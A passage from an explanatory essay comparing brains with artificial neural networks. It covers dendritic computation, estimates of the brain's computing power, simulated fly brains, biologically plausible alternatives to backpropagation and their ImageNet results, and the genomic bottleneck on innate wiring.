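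The recordings show the unusual response, but the XOR result comes from simulation and may depend on timing. In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) tested models of three human neurons with more realistic inputs. The XOR-like behaviour persisted when the synapses were active at scattered times, wherever they were on the dendrites, but disappeared when they were all active at the same instant.

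Even if human neurons do compute XOR in life, artificial networks can do it cheaply. Two ReLU units and a weighted sum are enough:

output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. The human dendrite saves a couple of units here. A sceptic would need an example where the saving grows as the task gets harder.

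### Adding dendrites to artificial networks

A more direct test is to put the missing structure into an artificial network and see whether it learns better. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) did this for image recognition. Each artificial dendrite received only 16 pixels and passed its output to a single cell body. In the most efficient version, those pixels came from one small patch of the image. They trained these networks with backpropagation and compared them with ordinary ones, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

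The dendritic networks matched the best ordinary networks with 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. On photographs of clothing, the small-patch version reached 90.3% accuracy at best, against 89.3% for the ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, it reached 57.0% against 49.1%. The gap was widest when the networks were trained on one class of image at a time, with the small-patch version scoring 59.7% and the ordinary network 28.5%.

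These networks were small, and they were compared with a weak baseline. Convolutional networks, which also process small patches of an image, have scored well above 90% on CIFAR-10 for years. Sparse connections and restricted inputs explained part of the gain, and some networks with random sparse connections performed nearly as well as the dendritic ones. The smaller networks also didn't save computation in practice, because standard software computes the missing connections and then discards the results.

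Wu, Zhao and colleagues, in later work with Poirazi, studied dendrites separately from sparse wiring in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026). They gave every neuron in a standard image-recognition network several dendrites, each with its own threshold-like function, and then cut the number of neurons to keep the total parameter count the same. If each neuron has K dendrites, the number of neurons in a layer has to fall by a factor of √K, so giving each neuron 16 dendrites leaves a quarter of the neurons.

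On ImageNet, the networks with dendrites were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, as long as they had at least a quarter as many neurons. So for a fixed number of parameters, dendrites added little or no learning capacity. They did reduce communication, because fewer neurons have fewer outputs to send. This can save a lot of energy, since fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Brains face a similar problem, because long-distance wiring takes up much of their volume. Dendrites may well have evolved partly to save space and energy, which supports the efficiency claim but not the impossibility claim.

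### What a multiplier does to estimates of the brain's computation

If each biological neuron is worth 100 to 1,000 artificial ones, the practical effect depends on how much computation the brain does to begin with. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence and interviewed more than 30 experts. He measured computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as additions or multiplications.

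His main estimate starts from the brain's synapses, which number about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. He assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. At one operation per spike, the brain needs that many operations per second. His full range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, with the upper end allowing for a hundred operations per spike. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

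Multiplying the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ by 100 gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The same adjustments raise the figure of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸. They are probably too large, because the top of the original range already allows for some complexity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar adjustment in 2005. He allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for interactions in the dendrites and arrived at 10¹⁹.

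The imitation experiments allow a separate calculation. A network with 10 million parameters does about 20 million operations each time it runs, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Running it every millisecond takes 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ for 100 billion neurons. With the 8,000-parameter model of the same cell, the total falls to about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. Both totals are probably too high, since most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each. But the choice of model alone changes the total more than a thousandfold, so a multiplier of 1,000 is hardly a measured property of neurons.

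A leading AI chip now performs more than 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and the largest data centres hold over 100,000 such chips, which together can perform about 10²⁰ operations per second. That is the top of the range after the larger multiplier. Carlsmith stresses that memory and the movement of data matter as well as raw speed. Training also takes far more computation than running a finished system. In one of his examples, training an image-recognition network took about 10¹⁹ operations, while classifying a picture took about 10¹⁰.

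A multiplier on each neuron would also apply to training, and could turn a $100 million training run into a $100 billion one. That would be a serious obstacle in practice, but because the multiplier is fixed, it could only delay a system that would otherwise work.

### Fly brains built from crude neurons

Simulated fly brains offer evidence from the opposite approach, because they keep the brain's wiring and simplify nearly everything else. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used an electron microscope map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain to build a working model of about 127,400 neurons. Every neuron was an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit with no dendrites. They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the map, and used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter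 to set whether it excited or inhibited others. The only number left to adjust was the strength per synapse.

When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, this triggered a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, as it does in a real fly. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, and was wrong about 4. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 87%. Of all 164 predictions the researchers tested, 91% were right, or 84% if the light experiment is excluded.

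The model's errors show what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron that normally quiets active cells has no effect. The model was also wrong about a neuron called Usnea. Further tests suggested that Usnea releases neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model does not include.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their network had 45,669 simple neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. The connectome, a map of neural connections, determined which neurons were connected and the relative strengths of the connections. The researchers set the 734 remaining unknown parameters, such as how fast each type of neuron responds, by training the network with backpropagation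 to detect motion in video.

The network was trained without any recordings from real neurons, yet its behaviour agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten best versions of the network correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and identified the cells that detect the direction of movement.

Some biological detail was necessary. The network still predicted the responses to light and dark when the 734 numbers were set at random, but it did poorly on direction. It did about as badly when the researchers merged the cell types into three broad classes (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed). Cell types therefore mattered much more in this circuit than spikes or dendrites, which most of the model's neurons lacked.

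The result may not carry over to the human cortex. Many neurons in the fly's visual system are so small that treating each one as a single point is a good approximation, but Lappalainen and colleagues had to model one unusually large cell as separate compartments. Pyramidal cells in the cortex, with their long dendrites, look more like that large cell.

Neither model learns from experience. Backpropagation in the motion network filled in values that the microscope could not measure, and evolution and growth had already supplied the wiring. A living fly can learn to avoid a smell that was paired with an electric shock, because dopamine weakens particular synapses in a region called the mushroom body. The whole-brain model includes that region's neurons, but its synapses never change, so it cannot learn from the shocks.

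## How the brain and backpropagation decide what to change

When a fly learns to avoid a smell, some of its synapses change strength, much as the weights of an artificial network change in training. Neuroscientists call this synaptic plasticity, and they know many ways a single synapse can strengthen or weaken. They don't know how the brain solves the credit assignment problem, which is coordinating these changes so that the animal gets better at something. Backpropagation solves this problem for artificial networks, but several of its steps look impossible for a brain. The brain may therefore use a different rule, which could be better or worse than backpropagation.

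### Backpropagation by hand

Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, use a small example. One input, x, feeds one hidden unit, h, which feeds two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The weights on these three connections, w, a and b, all start at 1, and each unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. The input is 1, and the correct outputs are −1 for y₁ and 1 for y₂.

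The forward pass computes the outputs:

h = w × x = 1 × 1 = 1

y₁ = a × h = 1 × 1 = 1

y₂ = b × h = 1 × 1 = 1

The first output is too high by 2 and the second is correct, so the squared errors add up to 4.

The backward pass starts from the outputs. The slope of a squared error is twice the error, which gives 4 for y₁ and 0 for y₂. The chain rule of calculus then gives the slope for anything earlier in the network. It multiplies the slopes along each path to the outputs and adds up the paths:

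slope for a = 4 × h = 4

slope for b = 0 × h = 0

slope for h = 4 × a + 0 × b = 4

slope for w = (slope for h) × x = 4

A step of one tenth of the slope lowers a and w to 0.6 and leaves b at 1. A new forward pass gives h = 0.6, y₁ = 0.36 and y₂ = 0.6, and the total squared error drops from 4 to about 2.01. The second output was correct before this step, but lowering w reduced it too, so later steps will have to correct it.

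Large networks use the same procedure, layer by layer. The backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and it produces a slope for every parameter, even if there are billions.

### Why a brain would struggle to do this

The slope for h depends on a and b, the weights on the connections leading out of the hidden unit. If a were negative, the same error at y₁ would call for a higher h instead of a lower one. A computer can look up a. A synapse carries signals in only one direction, so a brain would need a second connection running back from the output, and would have to keep its strength equal to a as a changed. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) point out in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* that early visual areas would need precise information about billions of synapses in later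 areas, and that no known mechanism could deliver it.

Backpropagation also has two separate phases. The network computes its outputs, and then errors travel back while h stays fixed at 1. But neurons in the cortex continuously send and receive signals in both directions, so feedback about an error could get mixed up with signals about what the animal is seeing, as Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) note in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*.

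The network also has to store its activities, because the slope for a uses the value of h from the forward pass and the slope for w uses x. In a deep network, the first layer has to keep its values until the error has come back through all the later layers.

Finally, backpropagation gives each unit its own exact error, positive or negative. A neuron could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, but Guerguiev and colleagues think this would work badly if a single neuron carried each signal. As the error approached zero, random variation in the spikes would keep flipping the signal's sign, strengthening synapses that should weaken.

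Another difference seems harmless. Training can change an artificial weight from positive to negative, but a biological neuron generally either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, reports that networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units can train as efficiently as ordinary ones if the inhibition keeps the excitatory signals centred and on a standard scale.

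### Learning from local activity or from one reward

Much of the plasticity that neuroscientists have measured is Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. A Hebbian rule uses only the activity of the two neurons that a synapse connects, and in its simplest form strengthens the connection when both are active:

change in a = step × h × y₁

In the example, h and y₁ are both 1, so a step of 0.1 raises a to 1.1. The same rule raises w to 1.1, and y₁ rises to 1.21, further from its target of −1. The formula has no term for the error, so the same activity produces the same change whether the response is good or bad.

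Hebbian learning can still pick out patterns that recur in the data. Galloni and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, in a network where only the top layer received information about errors. Units in the hidden layers became selective, but the patterns they preferred looked like the average image of a digit. Some units responded to more than one digit, and the network classified poorly.

Brains also have signals that indicate success or failure. Dopamine, for example, reaches large groups of neurons at once, but every cell gets the same signal, regardless of what it contributed.

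This gets slower as the number of neurons grows. Suppose that on each trial, N neurons each fire slightly more or less than usual, at random, and each variation adds 1 to the reward or subtracts 1. A neuron's own effect on the reward has size 1, while the combined effect of all the others is typically about √N. Averaging over T trials shrinks that noise to √(N/T), so it takes about N trials for the neuron's own effect to stand out. A million neurons would need about a million trials. Backpropagation computes all N effects from a single trial.

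*A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) describes the same trade-off more generally. Methods that use only an overall score improve more slowly and need more samples, especially when there are many parameters to adjust. The paper nevertheless argues that the brain may learn this way, using its own noise as the source of variation. The slowness is a reason to look for a more specific signal, but it doesn't rule out that the brain also uses a broadcast one.

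### Rules that might suit a brain

Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights instead of matching the forward ones. This can work because the forward weights come into line with the random feedback during learning. Suppose the feedback weights from y₁ and y₂ in the example are −0.7 and 0.5. The hidden unit's signal is then 4 × (−0.7) + 0 × 0.5 = −2.8, when the correct value is 4, so w rises to 1.28 instead of falling. But the forward weight a still receives its correct slope and keeps dropping. After three steps it has reached about −0.22, the same sign as its feedback weight, so feedback about the first output now pushes w the right way.

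The match is only rough, and it gets worse in deep networks. A milder option, sign symmetry, gives each feedback connection the same sign as the corresponding forward connection but not the same strength. Etter notes that this has performed nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet in some cases, so exact weight transport may be unnecessary. But the brain would still need some way to keep the signs matched.

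Predictive coding changes the activities first and the weights afterwards. In the example, training holds the outputs at their correct values, −1 and 1, and lets h settle wherever the total squared mismatch is smallest:

(h − 1)² + (−1 − h)² + (1 − h)²

The first term compares h with the value that the input predicts for it. The other two compare the outputs with the values that h predicts for them. The minimum is at h = 1/3, which leaves mismatches of −2/3 at the hidden unit, −4/3 at the first output and 2/3 at the second. Each weight then changes in proportion to the mismatch at the unit it leads to times the activity of the unit it comes from. So w and a fall, as they do with backpropagation, but b rises, which partly offsets the effect of w's fall on the second output. When the steps are very small, the second output drifts by 0.4 for every 1 that the first output moves towards its target,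 compared with 0.5 under backpropagation.

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) calls this principle prospective configuration. The network first infers the activity that learning should produce, then changes its weights to consolidate it. However, larger networks need many rounds of computation to settle. Settling also sends the output mismatches back through a and b, so the standard version still needs weight transport.

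Dendritic target propagation, the method of Galloni and colleagues, relies on the shape of the pyramidal cell, which receives signals from the senses near its cell body and signals from higher areas on its distant dendrites. While the network processes an image without a teaching signal, inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the input from higher areas, which keeps the distant dendrites quiet. A teaching signal then nudges the output neurons towards the correct answer. This changes the input from higher areas, and the part that the inhibition doesn't cancel serves as the error. The error determines how much the cell's synapses change and in which direction. It also nudges the cell's firing, which passes the correction to the layer below.

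The method works with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, and even when the forward and feedback synapses start out different and learn independently. But it depends heavily on the cancelling neurons. When Galloni and colleagues left the inputs to those neurons at random values, the cancellation failed and the network classified poorly. The test was also small, using a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits. The method also needs a teaching signal, and nobody knows whether the brain has signals that specify the correct output. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a newer model that learns continuously and so needs neither separate phases nor stored activities.

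In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. In one version, the first pass uses an image of a digit with the correct label attached, and the second uses an image with a wrong label. Each layer has a score called goodness, such as the sum of its squared activities, and adjusts its own weights to raise that score on the first pass and lower it on the second. To classify a new image, the network tries every label and picks the one with the highest goodness.

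Forward-Forward learning sends no errors backwards, so it needs no weight transport, and a layer can discard its activities once it has updated, which saves memory. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) lists memory use and distance from biology as two standing complaints about backpropagation. But the layers coordinate poorly, because an early layer gets no information about what later layers need from it. A brain learning this way would also need a supply of wrong examples.

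### Results on large tasks

For years, most of these rules worked only on small problems. The newest results come much closer to backpropagation, at least in image recognition. Each row of the table compares a rule's accuracy on ImageNet with that of backpropagation on the same type of network.

| Rule | Network | Accuracy | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | 32-layer convolutional | 44.2% | 69.2% |
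| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | 32-layer convolutional | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Direct feedback alignment | small transformer | 0.7% | 73.6% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | small transformer | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | 10-layer convolutional | 86.8% (correct label in top five guesses) | 87.8% (same measure) |

The first four rows come from *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each part of the network through fixed random weights. It failed almost completely on the transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed weights, because the correct feedback changes with the network's activity. Their nonlinear version adds small side networks at different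 points in the main network. Each one learns to predict the answer from the activity at its point, and its slopes are used as feedback.

That recovers most of the loss, but the method still uses some backpropagation. Lin and colleagues divided each ImageNet network into three blocks and trained the layers inside each block with ordinary gradients. The two-layer side networks also learn by gradients. When the researchers divided a 32-layer network into more blocks, accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the nonlinear version scored 55.4% with four blocks and 50.5% with sixteen, compared with 68.0% for backpropagation. The plain version fell from 27.2% to 15.2%.

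The predictive coding result is more impressive. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reported results close to backpropagation's with 15 hidden layers, but on Tiny ImageNet, a much smaller test. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained on the full-size photographs and scored about one percentage point below backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation lets the network settle twice, once with its outputs nudged slightly towards the correct answer and once slightly away from it. The weights then change according to the difference between the two states.

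As the nudge shrinks, these changes approach the slopes that backpropagation would compute. Predictive coding more often pushes the outputs directly towards their target values, as in the small example above. Kerjan and colleagues found that this direct method did about as well as nudging on CIFAR-100 but much worse on a shrunken version of ImageNet. So the version that scaled best was the one designed to approximate backpropagation. This gives some support to the idea that a brain could do something like backpropagation, but little to the idea that a different principle would do better.

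I have found no comparable result for forward-forward learning.

Lin and colleagues tested PEPITA, another method that replaces the backward pass with an extra forward pass. It reached 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.4% for backpropagation on the same small network.

ImageNet networks are also tiny by current standards. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) surveyed the field in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* and found that the largest demonstrations still rely mainly on backpropagation or closely related methods. Nobody has yet shown that a rule without backpropagation's biologically implausible steps can train a leading language model.

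### Signals for individual neurons in the cortex

Backpropagation, predictive coding and dendritic target propagation all send different signals to different neurons. Until recently there was no direct evidence that the cortex does this. Such evidence is hard to find because researchers don't normally know whether a given neuron should become more or less active for an animal to improve.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, got around this by deciding how each neuron's activity would affect the task. They picked eight or ten pyramidal cells in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex and split them at random into two equal groups. A computer measured the cells' activity and used it to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the first group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity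 in the second turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the difficulty so that chance activity would succeed about half the time.

Six mice trained for 14 days. They succeeded in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the last six. The first group of cells kept up its activity while the second group became quieter. The two groups were intermingled in the same patch of cortex, so the mice could not have succeeded by raising or lowering activity across the whole area.

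Francioni and colleagues looked for teaching signals using a protein that glows when a cell is active. They recorded at two points on each cell, one near the cell body and one further up the main dendrite. The two points nearly always lit up together, but their relative brightness varied. The researchers worked out how bright the dendrite usually was for a given signal near the cell body, then measured how far above or below that level it was in each event.

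The dendrites of the two groups shifted in opposite directions, whereas a single signal broadcast to all the cells should have shifted them in the same direction. When the pattern was turning towards the target, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the first group and weak in the second. When it was turning away, the reverse was true. All six mice showed the effect. It also held among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations, so it wasn't simply a by-product of firing. The differences were small, at about 0.15 standard deviations. Using the dendritic signals from all the recorded cells, a simple classifier predicted with 57% accuracy whether a trial was about to succeed, compared with 49% on shuffled data.

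In a second set of mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons that act on the distant dendrites. This eliminated the opposing signals, and the mice did not learn. They succeeded in 51% of trials early in training and 56% late, neither clearly better than chance.

The stimulation may have reduced learning for reasons unrelated to teaching signals. In a separate measurement, the same kind of stimulation cut activity near the cell bodies by almost 80%, and cells that are mostly silent may learn less. Francioni and colleagues reset the difficulty to allow for the lower activity, but that only ensured the task was no harder at the start.

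*Nature* published the study in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led the research, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from broadcast signals "works, but it's inefficient", because all the neurons and synapses get basically the same signal. The experiment is good evidence that the cortex also has signals tailored to individual neurons, which makes one of backpropagation's least plausible features look much more plausible.

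The results from Francioni and colleagues don't show that the brain runs backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed whether the error was rising or falling, while backpropagation sends the error itself. The researchers say their results could also fit a form of target propagation, in which each neuron receives a target for its activity. They don't know where the signals come from, or whether errors pass from one layer to the next. They also didn't measure changes in synapses, so the signals might partly reflect what the cells were computing at that moment.

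### Could backpropagation be the better rule?

Most of the features that make backpropagation biologically implausible are problems only for a brain. A chip can read any weight, pause between the forward and backward passes, and store billions of activities exactly. The brain's learning rule had to evolve without any of these abilities, in cells that also have to grow, save energy and stay alive. It may well be a worse optimiser as a result.

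Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, spent much of his career looking for the brain's version of it. In 2023 he said he had come to suspect that backpropagation was the better algorithm, mainly because it seemed to store much more knowledge in each connection. He estimated that the large language models of the time had at most a trillion connections, against the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 held far more factual knowledge than any one person. He also stressed that identical copies of a digital model can learn from different data and pool what they learn by sharing weight changes, which brains can't do. This advantage comes from digital hardware, however, and another learning rule could use it too.

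Hinton himself has pointed out a weakness in the comparison of size, which is that brains have many connections and little experience, while language models have far more text to learn from and far fewer connections to store it in. A person lives for about two billion seconds, which works out at 50,000 connections for every second of life. A good learning rule for the brain would therefore get as much as possible out of each experience, even if it used connections wastefully. Knowledge per connection measures what backpropagation is good at, but it is a poor measure of how much backpropagation learns from each example.

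There is some evidence that predictive coding does better than backpropagation on that second measure. Oliviers and colleagues analysed networks whose units only add up weighted inputs, like those in the small example. They showed that predictive coding disturbs correct outputs less, provided that the overall level of activity stays similar from layer to layer. The advantage is largest in networks that are deep, narrow or already trained. It also led to faster learning in simulations, and they report similar benefits on small image collections. If this held in large networks, it would support the efficiency claim. So far the evidence comes from small models, and the ImageNet experiments give some reason to doubt that the advantage will carry over.

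The comparison also depends on hardware. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's chips are built for large, regular blocks of arithmetic, which suits backpropagation, and handle scattered local updates poorly. Lin and colleagues estimate that direct feedback alignment could cut the backward step in a 32-layer network from 3.45 to 0.24 milliseconds if all the layers updated at once. A rule that looks inferior today might therefore do better on a chip designed for local learning.

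The biggest gap in Hinton's case is that nobody knows which learning rule the cortex uses. Backpropagation has outperformed feedback alignment and forward-forward learning, but people invented all three, and the brain may learn in a way that none of them captures.

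## What is built in at birth: wiring and reward functions

A newborn animal has had little time to learn, yet a colt can walk within hours and a young spider can hunt without practice. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring specified by the genome, and that clever learning explains much less of it than AI researchers tend to assume. An artificial network that starts from random weights has no built-in wiring except the structure its designers choose.

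Zador points out that one system that answers questions about pictures trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers, and most of what a child sees is unlabelled. Other researchers had inferred that brains must have a very powerful way of learning from unlabelled data, but Zador objects that many animals have no time to learn this way.

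Deer mice provide some of the best evidence for innate behavior. Closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. Pups raised by mothers of another species still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from their foster mothers. *Complex computation from developmental priors* also gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea.

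Natural selection would favour inborn behaviour. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults do equally well, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month and they can breed sooner. Learning is useful when conditions vary too much for inborn behaviour to fit them. A fruit-eating animal might have an inborn tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

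This argument is harder to apply to humans, whose abilities are the standard for general intelligence. Zador accepts that they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. A spider's hunting shows that a genome can build a skill, but it is weak evidence about how a person learns chemistry. The animal evidence also doesn't establish Zador's conclusion that only a machine structured like a brain could match the particular set of abilities people have, since a different design might reach the same abilities. He also wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since made that example out of date, without anything like an animal's inborn wiring.

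### The genome is too small to list the connections

If the genome specifies the wiring, it has to do so in very little space. Each base pair in DNA is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, because 2³⁶ is roughly 69 billion. To name the target of every synapse would therefore take:

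100 trillion synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 450 terabytes

That is about 580,000 times the capacity of the genome. Most connections are local, so a more compact list could use fewer bits, but even at 10 bits per synapse it would be about 160,000 times too long for the genome. Michael Nielsen's description of the wiring allows about 700 bits for each connection, which brings it to about ten million times the genome's capacity.

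A small enough brain doesn't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons takes only about 91,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits.

A genome can describe a large network only if the network is regular. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes a few words and specifies a grid of any size. Under other rules, a growing nerve fibre forms synapses only on cells that carry a matching chemical marker. The genome can also specify one small circuit that the developing brain repeats many times. Any detail that these rules don't determine has to come from experience or chance.

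The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is far too small to hold anything like a leading model's trained parameters, which take up terabytes, so people must do the equivalent of that training within their lifetimes. Zador, by contrast, thinks the lack of space is an advantage, because it leaves room only for general rules that are useful in many situations. He notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so human DNA could have been much longer. But much of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences, so it is poor evidence that evolution could easily have stored more wiring rules.

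### Compressing a trained network

Zador calls this shortage of space the genomic bottleneck. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), he and three co-authors tested whether a very small description can hold a working skill. They used a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain. The small network received two binary labels, one for each neuron in a connection, and produced the strength of that connection.

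The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task. They then trained the small network to reproduce the large network's weights and replaced those weights with the small network's approximations. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digits. The table gives the large network's accuracy with the generated weights, before any further training. Guessing would score 10% on either task.

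| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to chance, so the skill depended on the pattern of connections and not just on having weights of about the right size. Compression worked even better for the video game BeamRider, where the network still played well from the start with its weights compressed about 3,500-fold.

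Compression also seemed to discourage bad solutions. In a simulation that rewards a cheetah-like robot for moving forward, ordinary training often produced robots that tumbled or slid on their backs. Robots controlled by networks compressed 4.9-fold ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

The results on learning were less encouraging. The researchers had hoped that a compressed network would learn related tasks faster, but one initialised for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers went better. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. But on CIFAR-10 itself, compressed networks started with a higher score and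 then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. Zador argued in 2019 that inborn wiring lets animals learn rapidly, but this experiment mostly supports the weaker claim that it lets them start with a skill.

The compression ratios are also far below 580,000. In principle, the smallest possible "genome" in this scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a larger network might compress much further. But nobody has tried the scheme on a network the size of a brain.

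A later experiment offers some support for that kind of scaling. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built from copies of one module, with a small network generating the connections between them. One task was to report whether the last n bits of a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, for every n up to a limit that rose during training. With 80 neurons per module, each added module required 6,400 new connections. Training the connections directly therefore meant adjusting more parameters with each added module, while the small network stayed nearly the same size. With smaller modules, the generated networks were also more robust to random changes in their weights.

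In both studies, the small network learned by backpropagation. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that their method is biologically unrealistic, because it writes what the large network has learned back into the genome. The results are still encouraging for engineers, because if compact wiring rules matter, a standard learning algorithm can find at least some of them.

### One algorithm for the whole cortex

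The opposing view is that the genome mainly builds a general learner. Jacob Cannell argues for this in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* and contrasts it with evolved modularity, the theory that the mind consists of many inborn programs for problems such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. He hypothesises that the genome supplies a learning procedure, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that people learn everything else.

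The main evidence against inborn programs in the cortex is its uniform structure. The human primary visual area has about 200 million neurons, but a genome could build it by repeating one small pattern, so the large number of neurons requires little extra genetic information. Different people have the same specialised regions in the same places, but this could happen without inborn programs if every region learned in the same way and the nerves from the eyes and ears always arrived at the same places.

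Researchers can test this by changing the input to a region. Sharma and colleagues redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which then developed a rough orientation map. The ferrets also learned to respond differently to lights flashed from different directions, though the tests could not show whether they saw shapes or fine detail. The rewired cortex works less well than a normal visual cortex. Cannell suggests that crude surgery may be the reason, but inborn differences between the two regions could also explain it, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

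Visual cortex can also take on a new function without surgery. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process those echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex. That region is very unlikely to have evolved for echolocation.

Many different learning algorithms, when trained on natural sights or sounds, develop features like those in the cortex. Cannell overreaches when he calls this a computational proof of the hypothesis. If many algorithms produce the same features, we can't tell from the features which algorithm the brain uses, or whether every region uses the same one.

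Nielsen, in Neural Networks and Deep Learning, takes the evidence for inborn programs more seriously. This evidence includes the fact that every known culture has music, dance, pronouns and swear words, and that particular abilities depend on similar brain areas in different people. He replies that varied behaviour can still come from a few principles, just as gravity explains the motions of both comets and planets. He admits that he favours a simple algorithm partly because researchers who expect to find one are more likely to try.

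Zador and Cannell disagree less about the cortex than it may seem. Zador also thinks the cortex may consist of many copies of one basic circuit, which would explain why visual and auditory cortex are wired so similarly. An animal could have a general cortex and still burrow by instinct if the instructions for burrowing are elsewhere in the brain.

### Inborn drives and a general learner

Adam Marblestone's position combines the two. In an interview with Patel, he described the brain as having two subsystems, a division he takes from Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing little and learns a model of the world. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reactions and reward functions. A reward function scores what happens, and the learner adjusts its behaviour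 to get higher scores. Pain lowers the score, for example, and eating when hungry raises it. Marblestone suspects that evolution stored much of its accumulated knowledge in these specific reward functions.

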